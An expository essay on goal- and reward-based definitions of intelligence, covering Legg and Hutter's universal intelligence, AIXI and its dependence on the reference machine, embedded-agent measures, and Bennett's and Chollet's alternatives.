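# Defining intelligence by goals and rewards, and the objection that physical systems have none

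## What goal-based definitions are and why physics poses a problem for them

Some definitions of intelligence are formulas that assign a number to each system they are applied to. Most of these formulas measure how well the system achieves a specified end, which may be called a goal, a reward or a utility function. Such definitions are teleological (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose). Physicists describe the same systems by their positions, momenta, charges and energies, and use equations to calculate later values from present ones. These quantities are physical observables, which anyone can determine by measuring a system's states and dynamics, and goals are not among them. This mismatch bears on whether intelligence could be a property of matter in general, as temperature is, or only of things that somebody has already decided to treat as agents.

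### From a chess rating to the ability to learn

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as "what is measured by intelligence tests". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". One way to order such definitions is by how much the system may know about the test in advance.

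A chess rating sits at one end. It turns a player's wins, draws and losses into a number, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 0.76 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. The board, the rules and what counts as winning never change, and a high rating is not evidence of skill at anything else. Chen (2026) makes this point in *On the universal definition of intelligence* with Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of chess and Go but could not solve problems outside those games.

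Definitions at the other end give credit only for coping with what is new. In the collection, the psychologist Herbert Woodrow defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a 2006 conference paper, Legg and Hutter argued that because so many definitions stress learning and adaptation, they imply an environment the agent does not fully know, so people cannot mean mastery of one fixed, familiar environment when they speak of intelligence. François Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency, which measures how efficiently a system learns, also belongs in this group.

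Chen's review covers much of the same range with six definitions: IQ tests, complex problem solving, reward optimisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. Chen assesses each against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's four requirements for replacing a vague everyday concept with a scientific one: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Complex problem solving does badly on exactness, for instance, because what counts as a complex problem differs between test-takers.

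A chess rating presupposes a goal, since without checkmate there is nothing to rate. The goal is less obvious in definitions based on learning, but an examiner can tell that a system has learned only by setting it tasks with better and worse outcomes. The AI researcher Roger Schank's definition, "Intelligence means getting better over time", does not specify what counts as better.

Still, the collection supports a weaker claim than Legg and Hutter drew from it. They found three recurring features: an agent interacts with an environment, it succeeds or fails with respect to some goal, and it adapts to different goals and environments. But the word "goal" occurs in nine of the 18 entries from AI researchers and in none of the 18 from collective sources. Dictionaries tend to mention learning, reasoning and solving problems instead. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) observe in *Open Ended Intelligence*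 that to set a problem is to set a goal, so the problem-solving entries presuppose a goal without using the word. A bare list of faculties ("Sensation, perception, association, memory…") doesn't presuppose a goal, but it doesn't yield a score either, and grading memory or reasoning requires a standard of correct recall or valid inference.

Wu (2020), in *Intelligence, physics and information*, quoted 14 definitions and also found that goals or tasks were a common feature, though most of the 14 also appear in the 2007 collection, so this is hardly independent evidence. Newer work also includes goals or motivation in its definitions. The monograph *Physical AI* (2026) defines its subject as a capacity of artificial systems to perceive and intervene in the physical world so as "to achieve objectives", and *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) puts motivation first among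 four traits that make up intelligence. Even Chen, who rates prediction above reward, adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions, and something can be a benefit only relative to a goal.

### Agents, rewards and bits

The usual formal setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems with numerical feedback. It divides a situation into an agent and an environment. In the notation of *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), the agent receives an observation $x_t$ at step $t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. Its history $h_t = (x_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, x_t)$ contains its observations and actions so far, and its policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each action after each history. A policy may be as simple as turning the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C.

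A reward is a number, $r_t$, that the agent receives at each step. Under a reward-based definition, one agent is more intelligent than another if its policy $\pi$ has a larger expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1 + \cdots + r_N]$. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter's mathematical version of their informal definition, the environment supplies the reward and so implicitly sets the goal. Weinbaum and Veitas reply that environments do not really give rewards, because some states of the world are more favourable than others only relative to a goal the agent already has.

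Rewriting the goal in another notation does not remove it. Economists give an agent a utility function $u(\tau)$, which assigns a number to each trajectory $\tau$ (here, the sequence of world states, observations and actions). Some neuroscientists, who treat the brain as a prediction machine, instead give the agent a probability distribution $g$ over the observations it would like to receive. For a creature that has to stay at 37 °C, $g$ puts nearly all the probability on that temperature. Levine shows that each form can be translated into the other. If $u(\tau) = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the observation at time $t$, making the preferred observations likely becomes maximising a utility. The prediction account also has a term that values information for its own sake, but someone still has to specify $g$.

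The system boundary determines which parts of the world count as the agent. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, models agent and environment as two coupled dynamical systems that interact only at "ports". The agent's next state depends on its present state and on the environment's input at the port, and the environment's next state depends on the agent in the same way. Where the boundary is drawn can greatly affect how intelligent a system is judged to be, as an example from Chen shows. An ordinary person controls a robot with superhuman strength and precision. If the boundary includes the robot, the combined system solves many problems that the person alone could not, although the only mind involved is still the person's. Chen uses the example for a different purpose, to argue against equating intelligence with problem solving.

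Two quantities from information theory recur in proposals that try to define intelligence without reward. Entropy, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, measures the uncertainty about a variable. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. The entropy used in physics is proportional to $H(X)$ when $X$ is a system's microscopic state. Mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. If a room is equally likely to be warm or cold, and a sensor is right nine times in ten in either case, the reading carries $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits about the room. Neither definition includes a goal, but both quantities depend on the level of description, which is the choice of which physical differences to track and which to average away. For example, the same gas has one entropy when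 described atom by atom and another when described only as "warm" or "cold".

### Four systems to try a definition on

It helps to consider the same four cases for every definition. They range from an object that nobody calls intelligent to one that people have called intelligent for decades.

| System | State | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | position and velocity | gravity and the push of the bowl's surface | push on the bowl, heat from friction |
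| Thermostat | switch on or off | air temperature at the sensor | heater on or off |
| Bacterium in a sugar gradient | position, heading, chemical trace of recent sugar levels | sugar concentration at its surface | swim straight, or tumble to a new heading |
| Chess program | position on the board, stored results of its search | the opponent's move | a legal move |

For small displacements the ball obeys $m\ddot{x} = -kx - \gamma\dot{x}$, where $k$ stands for the pull towards the centre and $\gamma$ for friction. Friction drains the ball's energy at the rate $\gamma\dot{x}^2$, so the ball comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts.

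The thermostat turns the heater on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. Between those temperatures the switch stays as it was, which gives the thermostat one bit of memory. Levine suggests wiring its output to an air conditioner instead. The device then cools the room when it is already cold, and the air conditioner keeps running as the temperature falls.

The bacterium, which cannot steer, alternates straight runs with random tumbles. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so on average it moves up the gradient. The chess program looks several moves ahead, grades the resulting positions with an evaluation function, and plays the move that leads to the best grade it can force. If it learns nothing between games, it may have a very high rating and still score zero on a measure of learning.

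### The objection

Put as an argument, the objection to goal-based definitions has three steps:

1. A goal-based definition gives a system a score only once there is a goal to score it against.
2. A complete physical description lists the system's states and dynamics, and contains no goal.
3. So the goal must come from an observer, or someone must infer it from the system's behaviour.

This form is a reconstruction, and the writers closest to it each assert a part. Weinbaum and Veitas come nearest. They say the definition presumes a clear boundary around the agent, an environment given in advance, and a goal that assigns values to states of the agent and environment. Their complaint, though, is that such a definition is not general enough, because it leaves out the processes by which boundaries and goals form, which they think are also a kind of intelligence.

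Physicists' versions of the objection start from measurement. Fagan complains that existing accounts rest on behavioural benchmarks or informational abstractions and so lack explicit grounding in physical law. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, accepts reward and task success as useful criteria but denies that they are enough to identify an operation common to brains, microbial communities and simple controllers. Both then run into the second step in their own work. Fagan derives an agent's total physical effect on its surroundings without mentioning a purpose, and has to add a mathematical operator to extract the "goal-relevant" part. Chattopadhyay's measure needs a set of valid futures, and what makes a future valid depends on the domain. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) also rejects universal intelligence as an abstract algorithm, but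 for a different reason, which is that any real agent has finite memory, computing power and bandwidth. One could accept those limits and still define intelligence by reward.

The second premise needs the most scrutiny. A list of particle positions and velocities doesn't contain a temperature either, but that doesn't make temperature a matter of opinion. Once a physicist has chosen a level of description, a fixed procedure gives the temperature of a body at equilibrium from its microscopic state. Perhaps goals can be derived from physical states in a similar way. The chess program's evaluation function exists as a pattern of voltages in a memory chip, and an engineer with enough patience could read it. So the absence of goals from the physicist's list proves little. The objection needs the stronger claim that, unlike temperature, goals can't be derived from states and dynamics by a fixed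 procedure.

An observer could supply the goal. Rich Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, took this view in 2016 after asking what a goal is in McCarthy's definition and whether a thermostat is trying to achieve one. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises his answer as saying that having a goal is a property of a system's interaction with an observer, and that one should ascribe a goal when doing so is a useful way to understand the system's behaviour. This is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. A system's score then depends on the observer, who may choose the wrong goal. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a machine that is extremely good at making paperclips but scores poorly because the examiner counts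 staples. A chess rating would similarly underrate a program written to lose as fast as possible.

Chen finds the problem in experiments with children, such as the marshmallow test, where a child who waits gets more sweets. A child who dislikes marshmallows has no reason to wait, and so will look less intelligent than they are. The examiner also has to choose when to count the sweets. Counting at every step favours a child who takes sweets as soon as possible, but an examiner who counts only at the end can't tell foresight from luck.

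An observer who doesn't want to choose a goal for the system might assign it every goal at once. Weinbaum and Veitas call this absurd, since any course of action that serves some goals will harm others. If all goals have equal weight, every policy gets an average score of zero, because each utility function $u$ is cancelled by its negative, $-u$. An average that can tell systems apart therefore needs unequal weights. Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure of reward across all environments, uses weights of this kind, which the observer must also supply.

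### Undefined, not unique or trivial

The alternative is to infer the goal from behaviour. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* notes at the outset that this is circular, since goals are what goal-directed systems push towards, and goal-directed systems are the ones that push towards goals. How serious the objection is depends on how strictly one interprets the word "goal". The objection also covers three quite different complaints.

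On a strict reading, most systems get no intelligence score. *The Teleological Mechanism*, another forum post, reserves purpose for systems that have something they use to rank one state of the world above another, which excludes rocks, planets and water. The ball then has no goal, and a reward-based definition leaves its intelligence undefined rather than zero. A defender can accept this, since viscosity is undefined for a single electron and is still a sound concept. The gap matters more for systems whose intelligence people do want to assess. *Ensoul* (2023) reports a distinction between systems with "real goals", such as humans, and systems that only look as if they had them, such as robots or bacteria. If that distinction is right, the definition also leaves the intelligence of bacteria undefined, and perhaps that of any robot, however capable.

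The agent–environment division can also fail to apply before anyone gets as far as a goal. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, complains that Legg and Hutter's definition fits poorly where there is no well-defined environment, goal or reward, and that programs which generate images or video often lack a clear division between agent and environment. Ng's replacement is the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce more examples of it. Let $S$ be the given examples and $\hat{S}$ the system's products. Choose a family $F$ of distinguishers, each of which marks an item between 0 and 1, and a rule $\sigma$ that summarises a set of marks. The system is $\varepsilon$-intelligent for that concept if no distinguisher in $F$ separates the two sets by more than $\varepsilon$:

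$$\sup_{f \in F}\,\bigl|\,\sigma(\{f(x): x \in S\}) - \sigma(\{f(x'): x' \in \hat{S}\})\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

A program passes the test for the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli if human judges cannot tell its frames from genuine ones.

The complaint is weaker than it looks, because one can restore the division by treating the user's request as an observation and the finished picture as a single action. The picture still lacks a reward, and Ng's judges fill that role. The definition needs no explicit reward signal, but an observer has to supply the concept, the distinguishers, the summary rule and the tolerance. Ng concedes that the choice is not trivial and answers that concepts become prominent through their fitness in some environment, such as that of human needs. That explains why people measure some things and not others, but the measurement still depends on the observer's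 choice. Ng also recovers Legg and Hutter's definition as a facet of the new one by letting the concept be "behaviour that maximises expected reward" and the judge be the reward signal, which confirms how similar the roles of judge and reward signal are.

If we interpret "goal" more loosely, the score exists but is not unique. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a theorist who studies a physical system, such as a robot of unknown purpose, and asks whether its actions are consistent with trying to achieve something. Several interpretations may be consistent with the actions, and the theorist wants to find all of them. Levine makes the general point that, without further assumptions, we cannot infer both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour alone, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour.

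A thermostat's behaviour can fit opposite pairings of belief and goal. It switches on when the room is cold and off when it is hot. This makes sense if we assign it the belief that its output warms the room and the goal of staying near 20 °C. It also makes sense if we assign it the belief that its output cools the room and the goal of getting as far from 20 °C as possible. In a heated room, the same behaviour scores almost perfectly on the first goal and almost as badly as possible on the second. Most people will find the second reading silly, but that judgment relies on their own preference for simpler explanations.

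John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures, then some utility function represents them, and it is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. But the theorem starts from a full ranking of all lotteries, which we can't get by watching a thermostat for a week.

The loosest reading of a goal-based definition lets an observer choose the goal after seeing the behaviour. Some goal then always fits, so every system gets full marks and the score carries no information. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post grants that any given behaviour maximises some fixed utility function, but doubts that this is what drives behaviour. The easiest such function to construct gives 1 to the trajectory the system followed and 0 to every other. Physics has less contrived examples. Wolfram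 Science, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's website, observes that whenever a physical system satisfies an implicit equation, one can view the constraint as a kind of purpose, and that a fluid flowing round an obstacle can count as adapting to it by minimising the energy it dissipates. By that standard, the ball has the goal of reaching the bottom of the bowl and always achieves it.

These complaints cannot all apply to the same notion of a goal. If most things have no goal, it is false that every behaviour fits some goal. A definition can avoid triviality by using a notion of a goal strict enough to exclude the ball, but it must then specify what the bacterium has that the ball lacks, in terms a physicist could check.

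## Legg and Hutter's measure of reward across all environments

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of the rewards a system would collect across every environment that a computer could simulate, where each environment has its own way of earning reward. The calculation doesn't use the system's own aims, so nobody has to discover them. An examiner has to make other choices instead, and the main dispute about the measure is over how much those choices affect the result.

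### Building the formula

An environment, $\mu$, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a player who keeps track of the results may do better by switching to zero or two.

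The environment supplies the reward because an examiner needs a way to tell the agent what the goal is. Few agents understand language, and building a goal into the agent would limit it to that one goal. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards to communicate the goal, as animal trainers do. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, and each environment determines what earns it.

Legg and Hutter admit that having the environment supply the reward is a simplification. They write that a reward is strictly an interpretation of the environment's state, and that the universe itself contains no rewards for particular agents. When a person touches something hot, the pain arises inside the person. But an agent with full control over its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the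 environment and rewards the agent. They make this system part of the environment for convenience, so their definition stipulates rewards that they agree are not part of physics.

The measure also has to weigh early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second overtakes it after step 640. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the agent effectively plans about 20 steps ahead, and every other value favours some other horizon. Legg and Hutter wanted no adjustable parameter, so they admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's value in such an environment is its expected total:

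$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t\right] \le 1.$$

This gets rid of the parameter, but each environment now has its own built-in preference between early and late reward.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. In an intelligence test, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. If simple environments have most of the weight, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average. It may still do badly in a particular case. For example, a player who has gained $10 for each of twelve "yes" answers should say "yes" again, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot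 anyone who says it a thirteenth time.

Kolmogorov complexity makes "simple" precise. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal computer $U$, the reference machine:

$$K(x) = \min_p\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a typical random string of that length has no program much shorter than itself. For an environment, the object is a description of its rule. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, which gives the universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$:

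$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Since no valid program for $U$ is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, so $\Upsilon$ lies between 0 and 1.

An example with only three environments shows how the weights work.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
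| Third | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores $0.9/8 + 0.2/32 + 0.2/256 \approx 0.120$, and agent B scores about 0.094. A scores higher even though B does much better in two of the three environments, because the simplest environment has 32 times the weight of the most complex one.

The full measure ranks some familiar systems sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score because its one environment, chess, has only a modest weight. Legg and Hutter expect a far simpler program to score higher. This program keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, which lets it exploit regularities found in many environments.

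AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, maximises $\Upsilon$ by construction. At each step it considers every environment consistent with its history so far, weights each by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and that approximations can come later. This seems fair, since many well-defined quantities are hard to measure.

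### The choice of reference machine

The choice of $U$ is harder to defend. Suppose that on a different reference machine the complexities in the example are reversed, so that the first environment takes 8 bits and the third takes 3. Agent A now scores 0.035 and agent B scores 0.143, which reverses their order even though neither agent has changed.

Kolmogorov complexity is considered nearly independent of the machine, because a program of some fixed length $c$ can make one universal machine imitate another. Changing machines therefore lengthens any object's shortest program by at most $c$ bits. For a string of a million bits, a shift of 100 bits is negligible. But the measure uses $2^{-K}$, so a shift of $c$ bits changes a weight by a factor of $2^c$, and the shift can differ between environments. In the example, a shift of five bits was enough. A change of units in physics preserves order,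 since an object that is heavier in kilograms is also heavier in pounds.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. They suggest restricting the choice to simple machines, and expect that switching between these would have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents. They still call the measure objective because it "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

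Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how large the effect can be by constructing a reference machine that favours any chosen environment, such as one that rewards winning at chess. On this machine, the one-digit program "1" produces the chess environment. Programs that start with between one and $n$ zeros and then a 1 never finish. After $n+1$ zeros, the machine treats the rest of the program as the old machine would. The chess environment therefore has complexity 1 and weight ½, while all other environments together have a weight below $2^{-n}$, which is less than a thousandth if $n = 10$. An agent's universal intelligence is then half its chess reward plus a tiny remainder, and Deep Blue moves from near the bottom of the scale to near the top.

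The same trick works against AIXI. Hibbard describes an environment with a built-in table of everything AIXI might do in its first $n$ steps, which gives AIXI no reward for those steps and some rival the full reward. If most of the reward falls in those steps and the new machine gives that environment a large weight, the rival can outscore the AIXI defined with the old machine, though an AIXI defined with the new machine would still come first.

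Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examined how AIXI behaves when it has a bad weighting of environments. For any computable policy, such as "always press the left button", and a small number $\varepsilon$, they construct a weighting in which AIXI is nearly certain that departing from the policy leads to "hell", meaning zero reward for ever. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, AIXI gives this belief a probability of about 0.91. While AIXI obeys the policy, the worlds with and without hell produce the same observations, so the evidence never changes that probability. Disobeying has an expected value of at most 0.09, so AIXI keeps pressing the left button unless the expected value of doing so falls below about 0.1.

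They call this the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, the same construction can bring AIXI's reward as close as one likes to that policy's reward in every environment. Leike and Hutter conclude that, when measured using a different machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They call Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". Hutter co-wrote both papers, so this conclusion is unlikely to come from a hostile reading.

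The problem arises because an agent's actions affect what it learns. An agent that never tries the right-hand button never finds out what the button does. A system that only predicts a sequence sees the next symbol whatever it guesses, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can help AIXI, but this changes the agent, and the measure still depends on the machine as much as before.

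One can object that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter call another of their own choices of machine unnatural. That machine has no program shorter than the agent's finite lifetime, which makes every policy equally good for that agent. Perhaps all natural machines would give the same results for the comparisons people care about, but there is no accepted account of which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight. Choosing the simplest machine leaves the same problem, because a machine's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it.

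Equal weights don't solve the problem for environments, just as they didn't for goals. Hibbard considered environments with a fixed, finite number of states, none of which ever recurs. He argued that the physical universe is probably like this, because it can hold only a finite amount of information and some irreversible process is always under way. If all such environments have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Averaged over all of them, an environment's past doesn't help predict its future, so learning gives no advantage. Hibbard thought that the weights should instead reflect the world we live in. He proposed generating environments from short programs in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, since numerical programs have been the most successful at predicting physical behaviour. This would make the weights less arbitrary,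 but it would also build in a preference for worlds like ours.

### The ball and the bacterium

To score the ball in a bowl, an observer has to describe it as an agent. The observer can treat the bowl's push on the ball as the observation and the ball's push on the bowl as the action, after dividing time into steps and rounding the forces to a few values. The observer then has to decide which symbol each push stands for. A ball at rest always gives the same output. It wins the coin game half the time, which is the best possible rate, if that output means "one head", but only a quarter of the time if it means "no heads".

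The ball gets a score without having a goal, because the environments supply the goals. Its score is probably low but above zero, since some environments reward an agent that never changes its action. Legg and Hutter say that their definition applies to systems that receive and generate information "with view to achieving goals", which would exclude the ball. But their formula does not include that restriction, and applying it would require deciding which systems have goals, the question the measure was meant to avoid.

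An observer who wants to score the ball where it is has to get the reward from somewhere else. The ball scores nearly full marks if the reward is for being at the bottom, and almost none if it is for height. As with the thermostat, the same behaviour gets a high or low score depending on the goal somebody assigns.

The bacterium looks more like an agent, since its sensing supplies the observations and its swimming supplies the actions. Its reward could be sugar absorbed, time survived or number of descendants, and these give different rankings. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

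Suppose an experimenter delivers the reward as puffs of sugar. Each puff makes the bacterium tumble less, so it earns more reward in an environment that rewards swimming straight and less in one that rewards tumbling. A system that could learn from reward would do well in both. By this standard, the bacterium has a useful fixed response but little general intelligence, which is a reasonable conclusion. But reaching it required an experimenter to make sugar stand for success at arbitrary tasks, and a physicist studying the bacterium in its pond would not find that arrangement.

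### Competent systems with other aims, and goalless ones

The measure also gives low scores to systems that are good at something other than collecting reward. One example is the paperclip machine that an examiner judged by its staples. Even if it understood each environment as well as AIXI does, it would get credit only where paperclips happen to earn reward. It might therefore score below a simple agent that keeps a table of past rewards.

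As a remedy, the forum post about that machine suggests measuring intelligence by how far a system tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are things useful for almost any final aim, such as energy and other resources. A paperclip maker and a staple maker would both try to harness the energy of stars, so an examiner could rate them without knowing either one's final goal. The examiner could then compare equally intelligent systems and look for the differences that remain. Here that would be the product, which is a reasonable candidate for the goal. The proposal reverses the usual order by measuring intelligence first and inferring the goal afterwards.

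This seems to be an improvement for long-running systems, partly because captured energy is a physical observable. The post treats it as a rough definition and gives cases that it handles badly. A system that wants to die as soon as possible has no use for resources, and a very impatient one will neglect them. A commenter adds that a system that answers a single question and stops has no later stage to save resources for. The definition also needs some way to distinguish pursuing energy from merely consuming it, because a forest fire spreads and consumes fuel quickly.

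Legg and Hutter accept that an agent with no objective, or no desire to act on its environment, might be intelligent in some abstract sense. They defend the use of goals by arguing that such an agent's intelligence would be unobservable and, "more importantly, of no practical consequence".

This is a persuasive reason to test systems on goals, since watching a system that does nothing won't show how clever it is. But "unobservable" here means unobservable from outside. Legg and Hutter explicitly don't care what a system is like inside, and would accept an absurdly large table of precomputed answers as intelligent if it performed well enough. A physicist has no reason to look only at behaviour. A chess program waiting for an opponent does nothing, yet an engineer could read its search procedure from the chip and work out how well it would play. The argument also covers only systems with no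 goal, so it doesn't explain why the paperclip machine, which has very visible effects, gets a low score.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, a newer paper, argues that motivation is part of intelligence. According to the paper, a system that only predicts has learned which symbols tend to follow which others, but no symbol is better or worse for it than another. To act, it must rank situations as good or bad, and it can do so only through grounding, a consistent connection between its symbols and things outside them. Motivation is the push towards the better situations, and it need not be biological. On this view, survival is just one difficult, long-lasting goal, and a program that follows instructions without caring could also be intelligent.

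The paper's argument doesn't establish that intelligence *requires* motivation. It takes five established definitions of intelligence and argues that any system with its four traits satisfies all of them. That would show that the traits are sufficient for intelligence, but not that they are necessary. Legg and Hutter's definition is also one of the five, so using the argument to support that definition would be circular. In the paper's main example, a human sets the goals for a language model that works on the internet. This is compatible with the objection from physics, which allows that goals may come from an observer.

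### Putting the agent inside the world

All the versions so far treat the agent as an abstract rule, separate from any body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* defends this, arguing that a computation gives the same result on any hardware. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks it is a basic mistake. Let $f_1$ be a program, $f_2$ the interpreter that runs it, and $f_3$ the body and surroundings in which it succeeds or fails. Performance is a property of the whole chain, $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, but universal intelligence treats it as a property of $f_1$ alone. According to Bennett, this is why Leike and Hutter could change the ranking by changing the interpreter. The thermostat wired to an air conditioner is a simple example, because the same switching rule has the opposite effect.

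Bennett compares the error to Descartes' separation of mind from body and, in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), calls it computational dualism. The criticism seems right when someone calls a program intelligent without specifying a machine or setting. It is weaker when someone specifies both and then compares programs within them.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the difficulties that arise when an agent is a physical system made of parts, can be altered by the world, and has to reason with models smaller than the world. Orseau and Ring had already built some of these difficulties into a measure of intelligence in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They start from AIXI, which has no limits on time or memory, so a real machine built to that design would compute forever and never act. They then remove the separation between agent and environment in stages.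 At first, the agent's program and memory are inside the environment, which can read and overwrite them, but an outside computer still does the agent's computation. In the final version, the environment does the computation too, just as physics carries out the workings of a brain.

Let $\pi_t$ now stand for the agent's whole state at step $t$, its program and memory included. The value of a history of such states is

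$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the environment produces the next state, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The best agent is the starting state $\pi_1$ with the highest value among those up to some maximum length in bits. This definition no longer separates actions from observations. For the ball, one would specify its starting position and velocity and let the laws of motion determine its path, without deciding which push means "one head".

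This deals with part of the objection. Orseau and Ring think of $\rho$ mainly as a weighted mixture of possible environments, which would again depend on a reference machine, but they also allow $\rho$ to be an accurate model of the real world. Known physics could then replace the weights based on program length.

The equation still requires a utility function $u$, as well as $\gamma_t$, but Orseau and Ring point out that the agent need not contain any representation of either. Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The agent is a block of cells containing a special pattern, its "heart", and $u$ is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good starting block finds ways to avoid them. If $u$ instead counted the cells that are on in the entire grid, a different starting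 block might be best, even though the cells and rules would be the same.

The system boundary also depends on $u$. Once the automaton is running, the heart may move away from the cells where it started, and the boundary between agent and environment may become unclear or disappear. Orseau and Ring suggest treating $\pi_t$ as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates. So in this version, the observer who chooses $u$ also chooses which part of the world to score.

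Bennett's alternative tries to avoid a separately chosen goal. It describes program, body and surroundings together as one system, and replaces environments with tasks, each of which combines a purpose with a means of fulfilling it. "Play chess" and "play chess and win" are different tasks. In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett 2025), a system's purpose is what it does, and one system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and others too. To judge how well a system will generalise, Bennett looks for the least specific rules that still complete the task, instead of the shortest ones. He reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic this improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over choosing the shortest rules.

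Those results are evidence about how to learn, but they don't solve the measurement problem. The comparison works only when one system's tasks include all of the other's. A bacterium climbs a sugar gradient and a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl, but neither does what the other does, so neither ranks above the other. And if a system's purpose is whatever it does, the ball fulfils its purpose perfectly. Bennett can answer that the range of tasks matters, and that the ball's range is tiny. But comparing ranges requires a list of tasks, and that list depends on the vocabulary used to describe the system's states. "Rolls to the bottom" is one task at one level of description and a vast number of tasks at another, one for each starting position.

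## Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills, over a chosen range of tasks. A giant table of precomputed answers would get almost no credit by this definition, although it would get full credit under universal intelligence if its answers were good enough.

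### How to buy skill

We can safely infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing the game and they must have used some general ability to learn it. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because a developer can give a machine any amount of skill at a known task without giving it any ability to handle an unknown one.

A system can perform a task well because its programmers built in knowledge, which Chollet calls priors. Deep Blue's programmers did this for chess, and someone who writes a chatbot by typing in an answer to each question they anticipate does the same. The intelligence involved is the programmer's, and Chollet compares the finished program to the ink and paper that record a mathematical proof.

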